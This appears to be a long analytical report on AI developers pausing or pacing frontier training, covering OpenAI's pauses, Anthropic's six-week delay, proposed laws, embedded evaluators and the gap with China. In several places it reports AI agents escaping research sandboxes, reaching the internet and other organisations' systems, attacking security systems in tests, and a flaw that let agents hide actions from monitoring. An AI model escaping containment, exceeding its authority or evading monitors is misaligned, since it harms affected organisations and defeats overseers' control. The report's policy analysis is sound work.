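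Holding back GPT-6.1 is a more plausible cause of lost ground, because that model might have put OpenAI back in first place in October. In November, OpenAI said that GPT-6.2 beat Anthropic's most powerful Fable model on a test of professional work, at a fraction of the cost. This is the company's own claim about one test, and Mowshowitz, who still mostly used Opus 5.5 in December, was less impressed.

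The revenue reports are harder to interpret. In mid-August, The Business Times put OpenAI's annualised revenue above $40 billion. On 29 September, Axios, citing unnamed sources, put its annual recurring revenue near $70 billion. Growth of 75% in less than seven weeks would be extraordinary, so the two figures may well measure different things. They give no sign that customers left, but they are too uncertain to show that OpenAI gained any.

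Investors' valuations are slight evidence to the contrary. Bloomberg reported in late September that OpenAI sought money at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. By November, the figure had fallen about 11% to $1.25 trillion, still far above the spring's $852 billion, and the company had put off its stock market listing until the following year. The fall came after the September pause and the decision to scrap GPT-6.1, but companies often ask for more than they get, and Bloomberg's November report doesn't attribute the lower valuation or the delayed listing to the pauses.

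### Why the pauses are weak evidence about the lead

The September rankings mostly reflect work OpenAI did before it slowed down. Any lasting damage from the pauses would show up in the models of the following months, when many other things would also have changed. And no one can observe how far ahead OpenAI would have been if it had continued at full speed.

OpenAI also had a strong product to sell while it held back a better one. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* reports that five days after Astra's release, OpenAI announced that a stronger model, which it was keeping in-house, had written a proof of one of the seven Millennium Prize problems in mathematics. OpenAI was therefore in a stronger position than the public rankings showed. A developer whose best released model was already behind would lose more customers by holding back the next one.

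Not all of OpenAI's main rivals were pulling ahead of it. Siegler (2026), in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, compared that August to a motor race under a caution flag, when drivers must slow down and may not overtake. He noted that Anthropic had also held models back, but acknowledged that the comparison is imperfect because the companies had not formally agreed to slow down. Four days before OpenAI announced its two-week pause, Anthropic had said that its own safeguards made a pause unnecessary. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* contrasted OpenAI with Meta, which was speeding up.

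Still, the pauses count against the strongest version of the stay-ahead argument, according to which a leading developer can't stop for even a few weeks without falling behind. OpenAI stopped some of its most important training twice and remained one of the strongest competitors.

For pauses this short, the test from the start of the report requires only a small reduction in risk. Suppose that OpenAI began with a 50% chance of leading when it matters and that the pauses reduced this to 47%. If the risk was 20% with OpenAI leading and 30% with a rival leading, the pauses lower total risk as long as they reduce OpenAI's figure to below about 19.4%. These figures are invented, but a developer that finds serious holes in its security could easily reduce its risk by that much by fixing them.

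### What OpenAI gained from the time

During the September pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws, moved between systems and reached the live internet. OpenAI fixed the flaws and tightened its network restrictions. This is a lot for 11 days, and it supports Amodei's view that a slowdown is more useful now that researchers can learn about the dangers from current models.

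But it also shows how little OpenAI knew about its own defences in August. The company restarted its largest run on 28 August because it believed the new requirements were in place. A model in training reached the internet 23 days later. OpenAI may have been right about its largest run, but it was wrong about its research environments as a whole.

The outside reviewers METR and Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations, also reported several new vulnerabilities, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them that it had patched every vulnerability affecting the safeguards on its released products, but they had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

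The models' behaviour also improved, at least in OpenAI's tests. The company gave models very hard tasks, along with an opportunity to attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving them. Its earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, attempted such attacks in 56% of tests without the usual safeguards, and Astra never did. OpenAI called Astra its most aligned model to date. Before the end of the month, it had decided that GPT-6.1 wasn't reliable enough at staying within its authority, a quality it had praised in Astra. A developer evidently can't assume that an improvement in one model will carry over to the next.

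### Why OpenAI said it slowed down, and why critics doubted it

OpenAI's stated reason was that its models' capabilities were growing faster than its ability to monitor, align and contain them. Altman wrote that the company had always said it would act in that situation, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

In an essay published three days after Astra's release, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no developer had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to continue "responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". His best argument for speed, which Willison (2026) quotes, was that the world will need powerful, aligned AI to defend it against other AI, for example by securing infrastructure and stopping rogue agents. He added that this must not become "an excuse for recklessness".

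His argument justifies some speed, but it doesn't require being first in everything. A developer could build defences with a well-behaved model that is good at security, while delaying a more capable model that it can't control. If OpenAI's own agents are among the dangers, training the next model faster also adds to the threat the defences are meant to counter.

Siegler lists several cynical explanations for the pause. OpenAI might want to make entry harder for smaller competitors, reduce its enormous spending before a stock market listing, or cover up a shortage of computing power. None of these fits the August pause very well. The pause didn't hinder competitors, because they did not have to copy it. A company mainly trying to save money would be unlikely to add monitoring that, by OpenAI's estimate, uses about 20% as much computing power as the models it monitors. A shortage of chips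 is harder to rule out, but it doesn't explain why OpenAI kept its chips busy with other experiments.

A better complaint concerns OpenAI's lobbying. Alex Bores, a New York legislator, accused technology companies of saying one thing while paying lobbyists to do the opposite, and pointed to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory outside audits in Massachusetts and other states. A company can sincerely pause its own training and still oppose rules that would let others require it to pause. But if OpenAI believes that competition makes restraint difficult, it has a good reason to support rules that also bind its rivals.

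Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, thought the pause was a good sign. In her view, pacing should mean taking enough time to meet a reasonable standard of safety, not delaying for a fixed period. By that measure, a two-week pause may be long enough or far too short, and OpenAI's second breakout suggests that the first pause was too short.

Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, also thought the effort was genuine, and said OpenAI would have lost even more researchers without a pause. If he is right, a developer can weaken its position by refusing to slow down. People who argue for staying ahead usually count the weeks lost to a pause, but not the researchers who might leave for a competitor without one.

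### Computing power and people for safety

OpenAI also changed how it divides its resources between safety and capability, a year after it changed its legal structure. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, told MIT Technology Review in September that the company had moved 5 to 10 percent of its computing power to safety.

Monitoring alone could account for the whole of Chen's figure, leaving little extra for research into why models misbehave. For example, if the models that OpenAI monitors used a quarter of its computing power, and monitoring them took 20% of that amount, monitoring would use 5% of the total. If the models used half, it would use 10%. Monitoring is real safety work, but it catches bad behaviour without removing the cause.

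In July 2023, OpenAI had made what sounded like a larger promise, to give 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to its new Superalignment team. The team worked on controlling AI much more capable than people. Fortune (2024) reported that OpenAI never kept this promise and turned down the team's requests for more computing power. Jan Leike, who had co-led the team, wrote when he resigned that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

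The two percentages are not directly comparable, because the 2023 promise covered only the computing power OpenAI had at the time. If its total has since grown tenfold, 20% of the old amount would be just 2% of the new total, and Chen's figure would be two and a half to five times that. So the shift in 2026 may be bigger than the promise OpenAI broke. But because OpenAI broke that promise, people have good reason to want more evidence than a rounded figure from an executive.

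OpenAI also began reorganising its safety staff before it disclosed the July incident. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*, reported on 11 July that the company was putting its safety and research groups under one vice president as Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, left.

This could make models safer. Safety researchers who work closely with the people training a model can influence it early, when changes are easier to make, and a research leader who is responsible for safety can't leave it to someone else. But the same person is then responsible both for making progress and for deciding when it is too fast. A company under pressure from rivals benefits from having someone senior who can object to a training run without being held responsible for the delay.

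OpenAI had already closed its Superalignment team and a team that studied whether the world was ready for AGI. In 2026, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had also disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks from its models. OpenAI disputes this, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*. These closures make it harder for outsiders to tell who is responsible for safety work at OpenAI and how much of it is done. They don't prove that OpenAI does less of it, since a company can close a team and give its work to others.

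In October, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. OpenAI said they had mishandled sensitive information and denied firing anyone for raising safety concerns. According to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, the researchers believe OpenAI fired them for their safety advocacy. Outsiders don't have enough evidence to settle this. Either way, OpenAI lost three people who had worked on monitoring its models, shortly after monitoring became one of its main reasons for slowing down.

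David Robinson, another safety leader, then left and criticised the company's culture in The Atlantic. Kommersant's *Глава отдела безопасности OpenAI покинул компанию*, a Russian news report, quotes his view that before developers build systems far beyond today's, they need new science to ensure that more advanced models act safely. More computing power for safety can support that research, but only if the company keeps people who can do it.

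### Slowing down after something goes wrong

OpenAI could probably have prevented the July incident with safeguards it already had. According to its own later tests, the safeguards that protected its released products at the time would have stopped the agents. But OpenAI hadn't applied its monitoring to every research run in which models used tools. Pausing in June to extend the monitoring to all of those runs would not have required a scientific breakthrough.

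Competition helps explain why a company might put off securing its research. Suppose that securing it in advance would take two weeks, while carrying on without doing so brings a 20% chance of an incident that would set the company back six weeks. Carrying on loses 1.2 weeks on average, so a developer that counts only its own lost time will carry on. Now suppose the incident would also harm others as much as another ten weeks of delay would harm the developer. If the developer counts that harm, carrying on loses the equivalent of 3.2 weeks on average, and securing the research first is the better choice. Gan's racing labs make a similar mistake when they ignore the danger they create for one another. In OpenAI's case, the others at risk include the more than 100 organisations it has told about unauthorised activity by its agents.

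An incident also makes it easier to slow down. Employees, customers and officials can see why the company is stopping, and rivals that have had incidents of their own are less likely to take full advantage. A developer that stopped without such a reason might face much more resistance from investors. OpenAI's experience may therefore understate the commercial cost of slowing down early. But it may also overstate that cost, because a company that plans a pause can move its work to safer systems gradually instead of stopping much of it at once.

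OpenAI slowed Astra because of the capabilities it showed in tests, and held back GPT-6.1 because of its behavior in tests. Neither decision was a response to an accident, so both are better precedents for a developer that wants to act before anyone gets hurt. However, OpenAI made both decisions after July, when it had good reason to take its test results more seriously than before.

OpenAI has also adopted a rule that puts the burden of proof on those who want to continue a run. When its monitors report a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. The rule covers individual runs, not the company's overall pace, and it works only if the monitors detect the breach. But it settles in advance what staff should do when they are unsure and would otherwise be under pressure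 to let the run continue.

OpenAI was able to correct its mistakes in July and September because the damage was limited. The stay-ahead argument is about catastrophes, which may leave no opportunity to pause afterwards, so a developer that slows down only after something goes wrong is relying on a smaller accident happening first.

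## Proposals to slow down together, and Anthropic's six-week delay

In July 2026, the same month OpenAI's agents broke into other companies' systems, AI company employees wrote a letter titled *Pacing the Frontier*. Two months later, Amodei published an essay with almost the same title, proposing that developers slow down together. By the end of November, six technology companies had signed a safety accord with the White House, and Anthropic had delayed its next model without waiting for others to do the same.

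### Three steps, and who has to take them

One of Amodei's reasons for writing in September was the escape of OpenAI's agents. Trent (2026), in *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee*, quotes his warning that within six to twelve months a similar swarm could take over the internet with a network of hijacked computers and cause "hundreds of billions of dollars in damage". In his November essay, Amodei summarises the plan he proposed:

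1. Companies admit embedded evaluators.
2. Democratic governments and the industry work together to govern the pace of AI.
3. The United States seeks cooperation with China on AI safety, while keeping its export controls.

A developer can take the first step alone, and Anthropic immediately committed to it. The second step depends on other companies too, because one company's slowdown doesn't slow the rest, and competitors that privately agree to delay their products risk breaking competition law. The third step is up to governments.

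The first step could make the second easier. Evaluators at several companies could reassure each company that the others weren't secretly speeding up, which firms can do in Fudenberg and Koh's model. But if only one company admits evaluators, it gives its rivals this assurance and gets none in return.

While OpenAI promised to match Anthropic's commitment, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said that the direction was right but the details still needed work, according to Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Say No?*

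### What evaluators have been able to do

METR was working inside Anthropic before Amodei wrote his September essay. According to *Same Song, New Ticker*, on the technology blog Tech Trenches, METR was there from 12 August to 29 October, and in its report of 5 November it attributed around 80% of the acceleration in progress to Anthropic's own use of AI. Outsiders could not have worked this out from Anthropic's released models.

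However, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Mowshowitz thinks it is valuable that developers let evaluators in, but that none has yet provided the full access the promise implied. Companies want to protect their trade secrets, and they also find it expensive and inconvenient to give outsiders unrestricted access.

According to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026), Amodei compares embedded evaluators to bank supervisors, who work alongside a bank's staff. But bank supervisors have legal powers. Rosenbacke and colleagues point out that an outsider at most AI developers can ask, warn or publish but can't stop anything.

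### The White House accord

On 29 September, President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). Trump said he would name someone to oversee it.

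NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) notes that the accord is voluntary and legally unenforceable, though Trump called it "morally binding". A company that ignored it would risk embarrassment but no legal penalty. The accord also sets no limit on speed, and in Gan's model, audits without one leave every lab with the same reason to hurry.

The accord's main advantage over the September promises is that it includes more companies. Meta had been speeding up in August while OpenAI paused, so Meta's signature matters more than one from a company that already favoured pacing. But getting all six to sign a limit on speed would probably have been much harder. Nvidia, for example, sells the chips that developers train their models on, and would presumably sell fewer if developers slowed down.

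### What Anthropic held back in November

Anthropic had planned to begin pre-training its next frontier model in November. Pre-training is the longest and most expensive stage of building a language model, when the model acquires its basic abilities from a huge body of data. On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay the start until at least January in order to "improve the security guarding its model weights and the quality of its alignment" (quoted in Rojas, 2026, *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*). He said that no incident had prompted the delay and that Anthropic would extend it if it wasn't satisfied by January.

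Anthropic also held back models it had already trained, postponing full internal use of one frontier model and pausing the general release of new ones, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*.

Dozens of technical employees had moved to safety and security work when Amodei wrote, and more than 100 others were following them, including some senior technical leaders. Most came from teams that advance capabilities. Anthropic had about 5,300 employees at the end of September, so 100 is about 2% of its staff, but presumably a much larger share of the people who build frontier models.

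Mathur describes what Anthropic has done with the time and the people. It has set up highly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models and is replacing software from outside suppliers with its own. It is also improving its training data and reinforcement learning environments. Before using a major new algorithm in training, it checks whether the algorithm would make models harder to monitor. It has also found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Amodei says AI tools are uncovering flaws on this scale across the industry.

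During the delay, customers could still use Anthropic's existing models, and its researchers continued smaller experiments. Amodei expects these experiments to make up for some of the lost time, but far from all of it. A company that delays pre-training can also keep improving models it has already pre-trained.

A developer that wants to stay ahead for the sake of safety has good reason to accept a delay that improves protection for its model's weights. Someone who steals the weights catches up with the developer immediately, and may run the model without any of its safeguards. If Anthropic trained a much more capable model before it could protect the weights, the company could lose its lead to the sort of careless competitor it fears.

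### A 14-day wait before a model helps build the next one

Anthropic is also experimenting with a small limit on the speed of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable versions of themselves. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that after training a model that "advances the frontier", the company will wait 14 days before using it for research on making future models more capable. During the wait, it can still use the model for safety and security work. Amodei wants the law to require a longer wait, initially 60 to 90 days, and compares the idea to the control rods that slow the reaction in a nuclear reactor.

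An invented example shows how this could work. Suppose that researchers would need 120 days to develop the next model if they kept using the old one, and that the new model makes them either twice or ten times as fast. During the wait, they continue with the old one. Ignoring the time needed for training itself, the next model then takes this long:

| Waiting period | If the new model doubles research speed | If it makes research ten times as fast |
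|---|---|---|
| None | 60 days | 12 days |
| 14 days | 67 days | 25 days |
| 60 days | 90 days | 66 days |
| 90 days | 105 days | 93 days |

A 14-day wait delays the next model by a week if AI doubles the speed of research, but it doubles the time to the next model if AI makes research ten times as fast. The rule therefore causes little delay now and would slow Anthropic much more if self-improvement took off, which is also when Anthropic would be most tempted to drop it.

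Tech Trenches complains that Anthropic decides what counts as capability research, and that the essay doesn't say who will check whether the company keeps to the 14 days. This is a weakness, because methods that make a model more reliable often also make it more useful. Anthropic could partly fix this by letting its embedded evaluators see a log of every job that uses the new model.

### The federal law that Amodei wants

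Amodei argues that voluntary measures can't ensure that every company complies. His proposed law has five parts, which UA.News sets out in some detail:

- Companies would have to assess the risks of a frontier model before training it and before using it internally, as well as before releasing it. They would also have to report serious incidents publicly.
- Government agencies or licensed outside organisations would test and audit models, and a regulator could block those that were too dangerous.
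- Every frontier developer would have to admit embedded evaluators.
- Developers would have to wait before using a significantly more powerful model to improve later ones, and the regulator could lengthen the wait.
- The law would slow the frontier itself, either by limiting the computing power that companies devote to capabilities or by banning the training and deployment of models above a certain capability level without adequate safeguards.

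Amodei prefers the second way of slowing the frontier, with the regulator setting the levels. This closely resembles the promise to pause that Anthropic gave up in February, but it would bind everyone. That answers the company's main objection to pausing alone. But it wouldn't strictly limit speed, since a developer whose safeguards were ready could go as fast as it liked. A cap on computing power would be closer to the common rule in Gan's model.

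Mowshowitz supports the proposal but suspects that companies could easily evade some parts of it. He thinks a company could satisfy the law with a risk assessment that revealed very little. He adds that Anthropic wrote one safety framework to comply with California's law and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as a separate document.

Anthropic had been promoting a much weaker bill in Congress only weeks earlier. According to Tech Trenches' description of a leaked draft, only the Commerce Department could have asked for a halt to a model. The department would have had to persuade a federal judge of an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The draft would also have overridden some state laws, though after the leak an Anthropic policy lead promised to revise that part.

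Amodei now says that states should be free to go further than federal law in most areas, and that companies that comply with federal law should still be liable for harm they cause. He may have changed his mind, or the draft may have reflected what Anthropic thought Congress would pass. Until Anthropic supports a bill with these terms, his essay is weak evidence of what the company will lobby for.

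### OpenAI's proposal for a limit on intelligence

A few hours after Amodei's essay appeared, Altman and Brockman published their own statement. They proposed a limit on how much smarter than people a superintelligence may become, because people could lose control of even a perfectly aligned system. According to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), the limit would rise over time, and developers would have to show that they had adequate safeguards before passing each threshold. The main criterion at the first threshold would be whether people can monitor what the model is doing.

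OpenAI wants to base the thresholds partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts each token (a word or part of a word) in a text. Perplexity is 1/p, where p is the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gives to the correct tokens. A lower perplexity is better, and a perplexity of 8 means the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens.

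OpenAI published its own perplexity figures even though they help competitors see how advanced its models are. This openness is useful in a race where companies can hide their progress. But perplexity measures only what a model learns in pre-training, and companies that divide text into tokens differently get different scores. Mowshowitz observes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that the figures for GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 differ little, although OpenAI released the models almost three years apart. A limit on perplexity alone would therefore have allowed most of the progress between them.

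The same figures suggest that a developer can delay pre-training and still make its models much better in other ways. But the perplexity of OpenAI's models has improved substantially since GPT-5.3, so delaying pre-training may set a developer back more now than it would have a year or two ago.

Amodei asks Congress to act and describes the powers a regulator should have. Altman and Brockman ask developers to agree on standards, but they don't explain what the government would do or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. They also say OpenAI makes major safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals follow comparable standards, and its September pause had a "real competitive cost", according to them.

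In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Brockman also write that competition helps prevent a concentration of power. If so, a developer has less reason to fear losing first place, since a world with several strong companies is partly what it wants. They say they would rather never build superintelligence than lose human control over the future, and that every frontier developer should be willing to make the same commitment. But OpenAI has not said what evidence would lead it to stop.

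### What Anthropic risked by slowing down alone

Anthropic acted without a binding agreement and announced the delay only 11 days after its shares began trading, but it had probably decided on the delay before the listing. NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO* reports that Anthropic's prospectus, filed on 26 October, disclosed a delay of more than a month in pre-training a new frontier model, to protect the model's weights from theft. Tech Trenches treats this as the same delay, which seems likely because the two descriptions match closely.

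If so, Anthropic wasn't defying its new shareholders, who could read about the delay before they bought shares. The company still raised $81.3 billion in the largest stock-market listing in history, which is fairly good evidence that a developer can disclose a short slowdown and still attract investors.

The prospectus also explains why a longer slowdown would be harder. Anthropic warns that its safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors" and that pausing training could delay revenue. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz writes that the company also tells investors it will lose to its rivals if it doesn't use AI to improve AI. Wharton professor David Hsu told CBS News, in *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, that Anthropic wants investors to fund a race towards more autonomous AI while it admits that safety may not keep up.

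A company caught in a race can be expected both to tell investors that its business depends on self-improving AI and to ask Congress to restrict it, even though the two may look inconsistent. Each developer needs the technology largely because its rivals will have it, so a rule that held them all back would remove much of the commercial need. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic says in the prospectus that pacing beyond embedded evaluators has to happen across the industry. The six-week delay shows that it was willing to go somewhat further on its own.

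Anthropic's revenue was $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 45% more than in the quarter before. If growth continued at that rate and the delay pushed all of it back by six weeks, revenue at any later date would be about 16% lower than without the delay. This is a rough upper estimate. The actual cost should be much smaller, because Anthropic has new models to sell in the meantime, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, which it released on 9 November.

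A pause doesn't save Anthropic much money either, since it has agreed to pay about $450 billion for cloud computing over the next seven to ten years and can't cancel most of those contracts. But it had about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June, so it could afford to wait six weeks, and probably much longer.

The jump in its share price on 30 November is weak evidence that investors approved. The index provider MSCI was adding the stock to its global indexes that day, which forced some funds to buy it. The shares had also fallen below their $83 offer price the week before, so some of the rise may have been a recovery.

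If Anthropic is as careful as it thinks, its delay has to reduce risk more than a similar delay by an ordinary developer would to be justified. To justify a delay that lowers its chance of leading from 50% to 47%, the very careful developer in the earlier example has to cut its risk from 10% to below about 8.7%, while a cut from 20% to about 19.4% was enough in the example based on OpenAI's pauses. By delaying, Anthropic implied either that six weeks of work would make its models considerably safer or that it expected the delay to reduce its chance of leading very little.

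The response of Anthropic's rivals is hard to judge so soon. OpenAI agreed that developers need common limits, but news reports of its statement mention no new delay to match Anthropic's. Even if a rival gets ahead in 2027, nobody will be able to say with confidence that the six-week delay was the reason.

Anthropic's earlier decision to hold back Mythos is better evidence of how much ground a developer loses by slowing down. In October, Amodei wrote that Anthropic had kept the model back from February to June and had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". That delay was nearly three times as long as the six-week one, yet by late September Anthropic had the top model on the Artificial Analysis index. However, Anthropic had kept developing other models in the meantime, and a delay in release is easier to recover from than a delay in training.

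### Whether the delay and the law serve Anthropic's own interests

Some critics think Anthropic wants regulation because it would keep smaller competitors out. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, accused the company in 2025 of "regulatory capture", in which an industry's leaders shape the rules to protect themselves. The economist Alex Tabarrok replies that real regulatory capture usually happens slowly and out of sight, whereas people are debating AI rules in public. But Anthropic had been promoting the leaked bill privately, which somewhat weakens his reply.

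The objection fits some parts of the law much better than others. Audits, government tests and embedded evaluators would take a larger share of a new company's budget than of Anthropic's. But the law would cover only developers at or near the frontier, so most small companies would pay nothing. The waiting period would mainly hold back whichever company had just built the most powerful model, giving the others time to catch up. The six-week delay can hardly be a barrier to competitors, because none of them has to copy it.

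The delay may be too short to matter. Amodei calls six weeks substantial because leads are so short, but comparing the delay with a rival's lead shows how much competitive ground Anthropic gives up, not how much safety it gains. The safety gain depends on what Anthropic does with the time. More engineers can speed up work on securing computer systems, so six weeks may well help protect model weights. Six weeks is much less likely to solve alignment for systems more capable than their makers, a problem for which Hubinger said in September that Anthropic had no plan.

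Others dismiss the announcement as public relations. After the September essay, Trent had described the risk of human extinction as Anthropic's marketing department, and Tech Trenches points out that the company's warnings this year have repeatedly coincided with product launches or fundraising. Anthropic launches products and raises money so often that some coincidence is inevitable. The more serious complaint is that outsiders cannot verify the delay, because they never saw the original November date and will not see when training begins.

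The prospectus partly answers this, because companies face legal penalties for misleading investors. The disclosure also came in a list of risks, where a company has little reason to boast. Even Tech Trenches accepts that Anthropic probably did postpone something. But a rival can't learn from the prospectus whether Anthropic is still waiting, which it would need to know before it could safely slow down in response.

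Amodei claims the delay was proactive, but Anthropic had already learned that its precautions could fail. NDTV reports that four of the company's models had escaped their test environments during the year and reached real computer systems, in sessions that lasted between 10 and 34 hours. Anthropic responded by suspending some cybersecurity tests and pausing its riskier reinforcement learning. The delay to pre-training may have had no direct connection with those incidents.

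### Giving someone outside the company the power to stop

Rosenbacke and colleagues approach the problem of pace differently. They don't ask how fast is too fast, but who has the authority to stop an AI developer and would have to answer for failing to do so. They want every company that builds or uses frontier AI to answer three questions publicly:

- Who inside the organisation can say no, and who answers for saying yes?
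- Who outside it checks the decision, and what can they do if they disagree?
- What happens when AI builds AI faster than anyone can check it?

A proper answer has to include a named person, a date, a number that someone else can measure, and a stop that the company has used or tested. Anthropic's delay meets this standard fairly well. It has dates, a length in weeks and a stop that the company says it has used, and Amodei put his name to the announcement. But the delay does badly on the second question, because no outsider had the power to order it or has the power to keep Anthropic from ending it.

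The paper proposes three measures. A company would record a named person for every important decision, along with any objections colleagues raised beforehand. An outside supervisor would have the authority to stop the company. The company would also publish how long it takes to build a system and how long it takes to check one.

The last measure is a simple way to notice when safety work is falling behind. METR's review of Anthropic took 85 days from its arrival to its report. Anthropic released Opus 5.5 during that time, and two more frontier models 48 days after Opus 5.5. METR wasn't trying to approve each release, so this is only a rough comparison. But if a full outside check takes longer than the interval between new models, evaluators will always be describing a company that has since released a newer model.

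Rosenbacke and colleagues don't expect companies to accept all this at once. They want developers to begin by publishing their answers, which each could do alone without revealing technical secrets or slowing down. A contract could then give an outsider the power to stop a company, and a law could eventually make the arrangement permanent. The researchers examined 50 older safeguards, from football referees to automatic halts on stock exchanges, and found that almost all began with one party adopting one rule.

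This is a sensible way around the problem of who moves first, but the easiest step, publishing the name of the person who decides, changes the least, because a company could do it and continue at full speed. The contract is more promising, because a single developer could sign one without waiting for Congress. Anthropic could, for example, give an evaluator the right to extend the January delay if the security work wasn't finished. Other companies would then have better reason to believe in the delay, and Anthropic would no longer be the only judge of when it was safe to end it.

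## When the rival is China

The law that Amodei proposed in November would bind all American frontier developers but no Chinese ones, so American companies could all slow down together and still lose the lead. They may also fear a Chinese winner more than an American one, because China's government could use powerful AI to entrench authoritarian rule even if the technology worked as intended.

### A second harm to count

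The test at the start of this report defines R as the risk of catastrophe if a rival leads. When the rival is China, people who argue for staying ahead often include lasting authoritarian rule in R. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, feared in 2024 that superintelligence could make totalitarian rule permanent. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) calls this fear reasonable but opposes the race he recommended.

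How much this second harm matters depends on a value judgement. Suppose that full speed brings a 20% risk of catastrophe whichever country leads, and that the United States could halve its own figure by slowing down. If China leads and there is no catastrophe, there is a 50% chance of lasting authoritarian rule. At full speed, the United States has an 80% chance of leading. Slowing is then worthwhile if its chance of leading stays above these levels:

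| How bad lasting authoritarian rule is | R, counting both harms | Chance of leading needed after slowing |
|---|---|---|
| Not counted | 20% | Anything above zero |
| A quarter as bad as a catastrophe | 30% | 40% |
| Half as bad | 40% | 53% |
| Equally bad | 60% | 64% |

The numbers are invented, but they show that fear of authoritarian power matters to the argument without ruling out a slowdown. Even someone who considers the two outcomes equally bad should accept a slowdown that leaves the United States with a 65% chance of leading. The required chances would be a little lower if the table also counted abuses of power by an American winner. Rendall and colleagues warn that an American monopoly on superintelligence could help a dictator at home.

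The more someone fears a Chinese victory, the more risk of an accident they will accept to prevent it. Rendall and colleagues quote a warning by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang that officials might tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control of AI rather than fall behind. The Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" similarly treated losing as worse than risking nuclear war.

Coordination is easier in one respect when the rival is a state. Beijing can order Chinese companies to slow down, so two governments could in principle arrange a slowdown that many competing companies can't arrange themselves. But no court could enforce the agreement, and each government would have to check what the other's companies were doing.

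### How far behind Chinese models are

Most published estimates compare open-weight models with closed ones, which isn't the same as comparing China with the United States. American companies also release open-weight models, and a Chinese company can keep its best model closed. The estimates are still useful because some of the best open-weight models are Chinese, including the GLM series from Z.ai.

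Epoch AI has estimated several times how far behind open-weight models are, most recently in the research listed under its *Open-weight models*. In *How far behind is open-source AI?*, the blogger yaroslavvb (2026) made a similar calculation for one Chinese model using Artificial Analysis scores.

| Estimate | Comparison | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | Open-weight and closed models, many benchmarks | 3 months |
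| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Open-weight and closed models, many benchmarks | 4 months |
| yaroslavvb, June 2026 | Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4, Artificial Analysis index | 3.4 months |
| Epoch AI, September 2026 | Open-weight and closed models, furniture assembly from photographs | About 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Open-weight and closed models, cyber tasks | 6–7 months |

The UK AI Security Institute has directly estimated China's gap, putting two Chinese models 4 to 7 months behind, but only on cyber tasks.

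These lags measure the time since a closed model first reached the follower's current score. The follower may need longer than that to reach today's best score. GLM-5.2 scored 51 in June, which matched GPT-5.4, but Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 was already at 60. Epoch's four-month lag in May came with a gap of 8 points on its index. At the recent rate of 14 points a year, a follower would need about seven months to gain 8 points.

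Public benchmarks may also make the followers look closer to the lead than they are. *How far behind are open models* compares results on public and private tests and finds that the gap is almost twice as large on the private ones. It also cautions that private tests may overstate the gap, because the people who run them often access Chinese models through outside hosting companies, which may serve degraded versions.

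The best Chinese models seem to be four to eight months behind the best American ones. The gap could be different if unreleased models were counted, and a company's best unreleased model matters most for AI that builds AI. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, says the United States is ahead but China is close enough to believe it can catch up.

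This gap is longer than most recent leads between American companies, which have lasted from about three weeks to three and a half months. An American developer that slows down alone risks losing first place to another American developer long before a Chinese one catches up. If a law slowed all American developers equally, they would keep their order and could use the longer lead over China. A six-week delay would use up just over a third of a four-month lead.

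### Whether a slower leader also slows its followers

That calculation assumes that Chinese developers continue at the same speed when American ones slow down. But a follower can learn from a leader's published methods, train its own model on the leader's outputs, steal the leader's model weights, or see from a product that something is possible. If Chinese progress depends heavily on these, an American slowdown would slow Chinese developers too. People who hold this view call China a fast follower.

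A simple model shows how much this could matter. Let the follower's yearly progress be

a + k × lead

where a is what it achieves by its own work and k measures how much it gains from having someone to copy. Suppose that the United States leads by 8 points on Epoch's index and that both countries currently gain 14 points a year. If American developers then spend a year at half speed, or stop completely for a year, this is the position afterwards:

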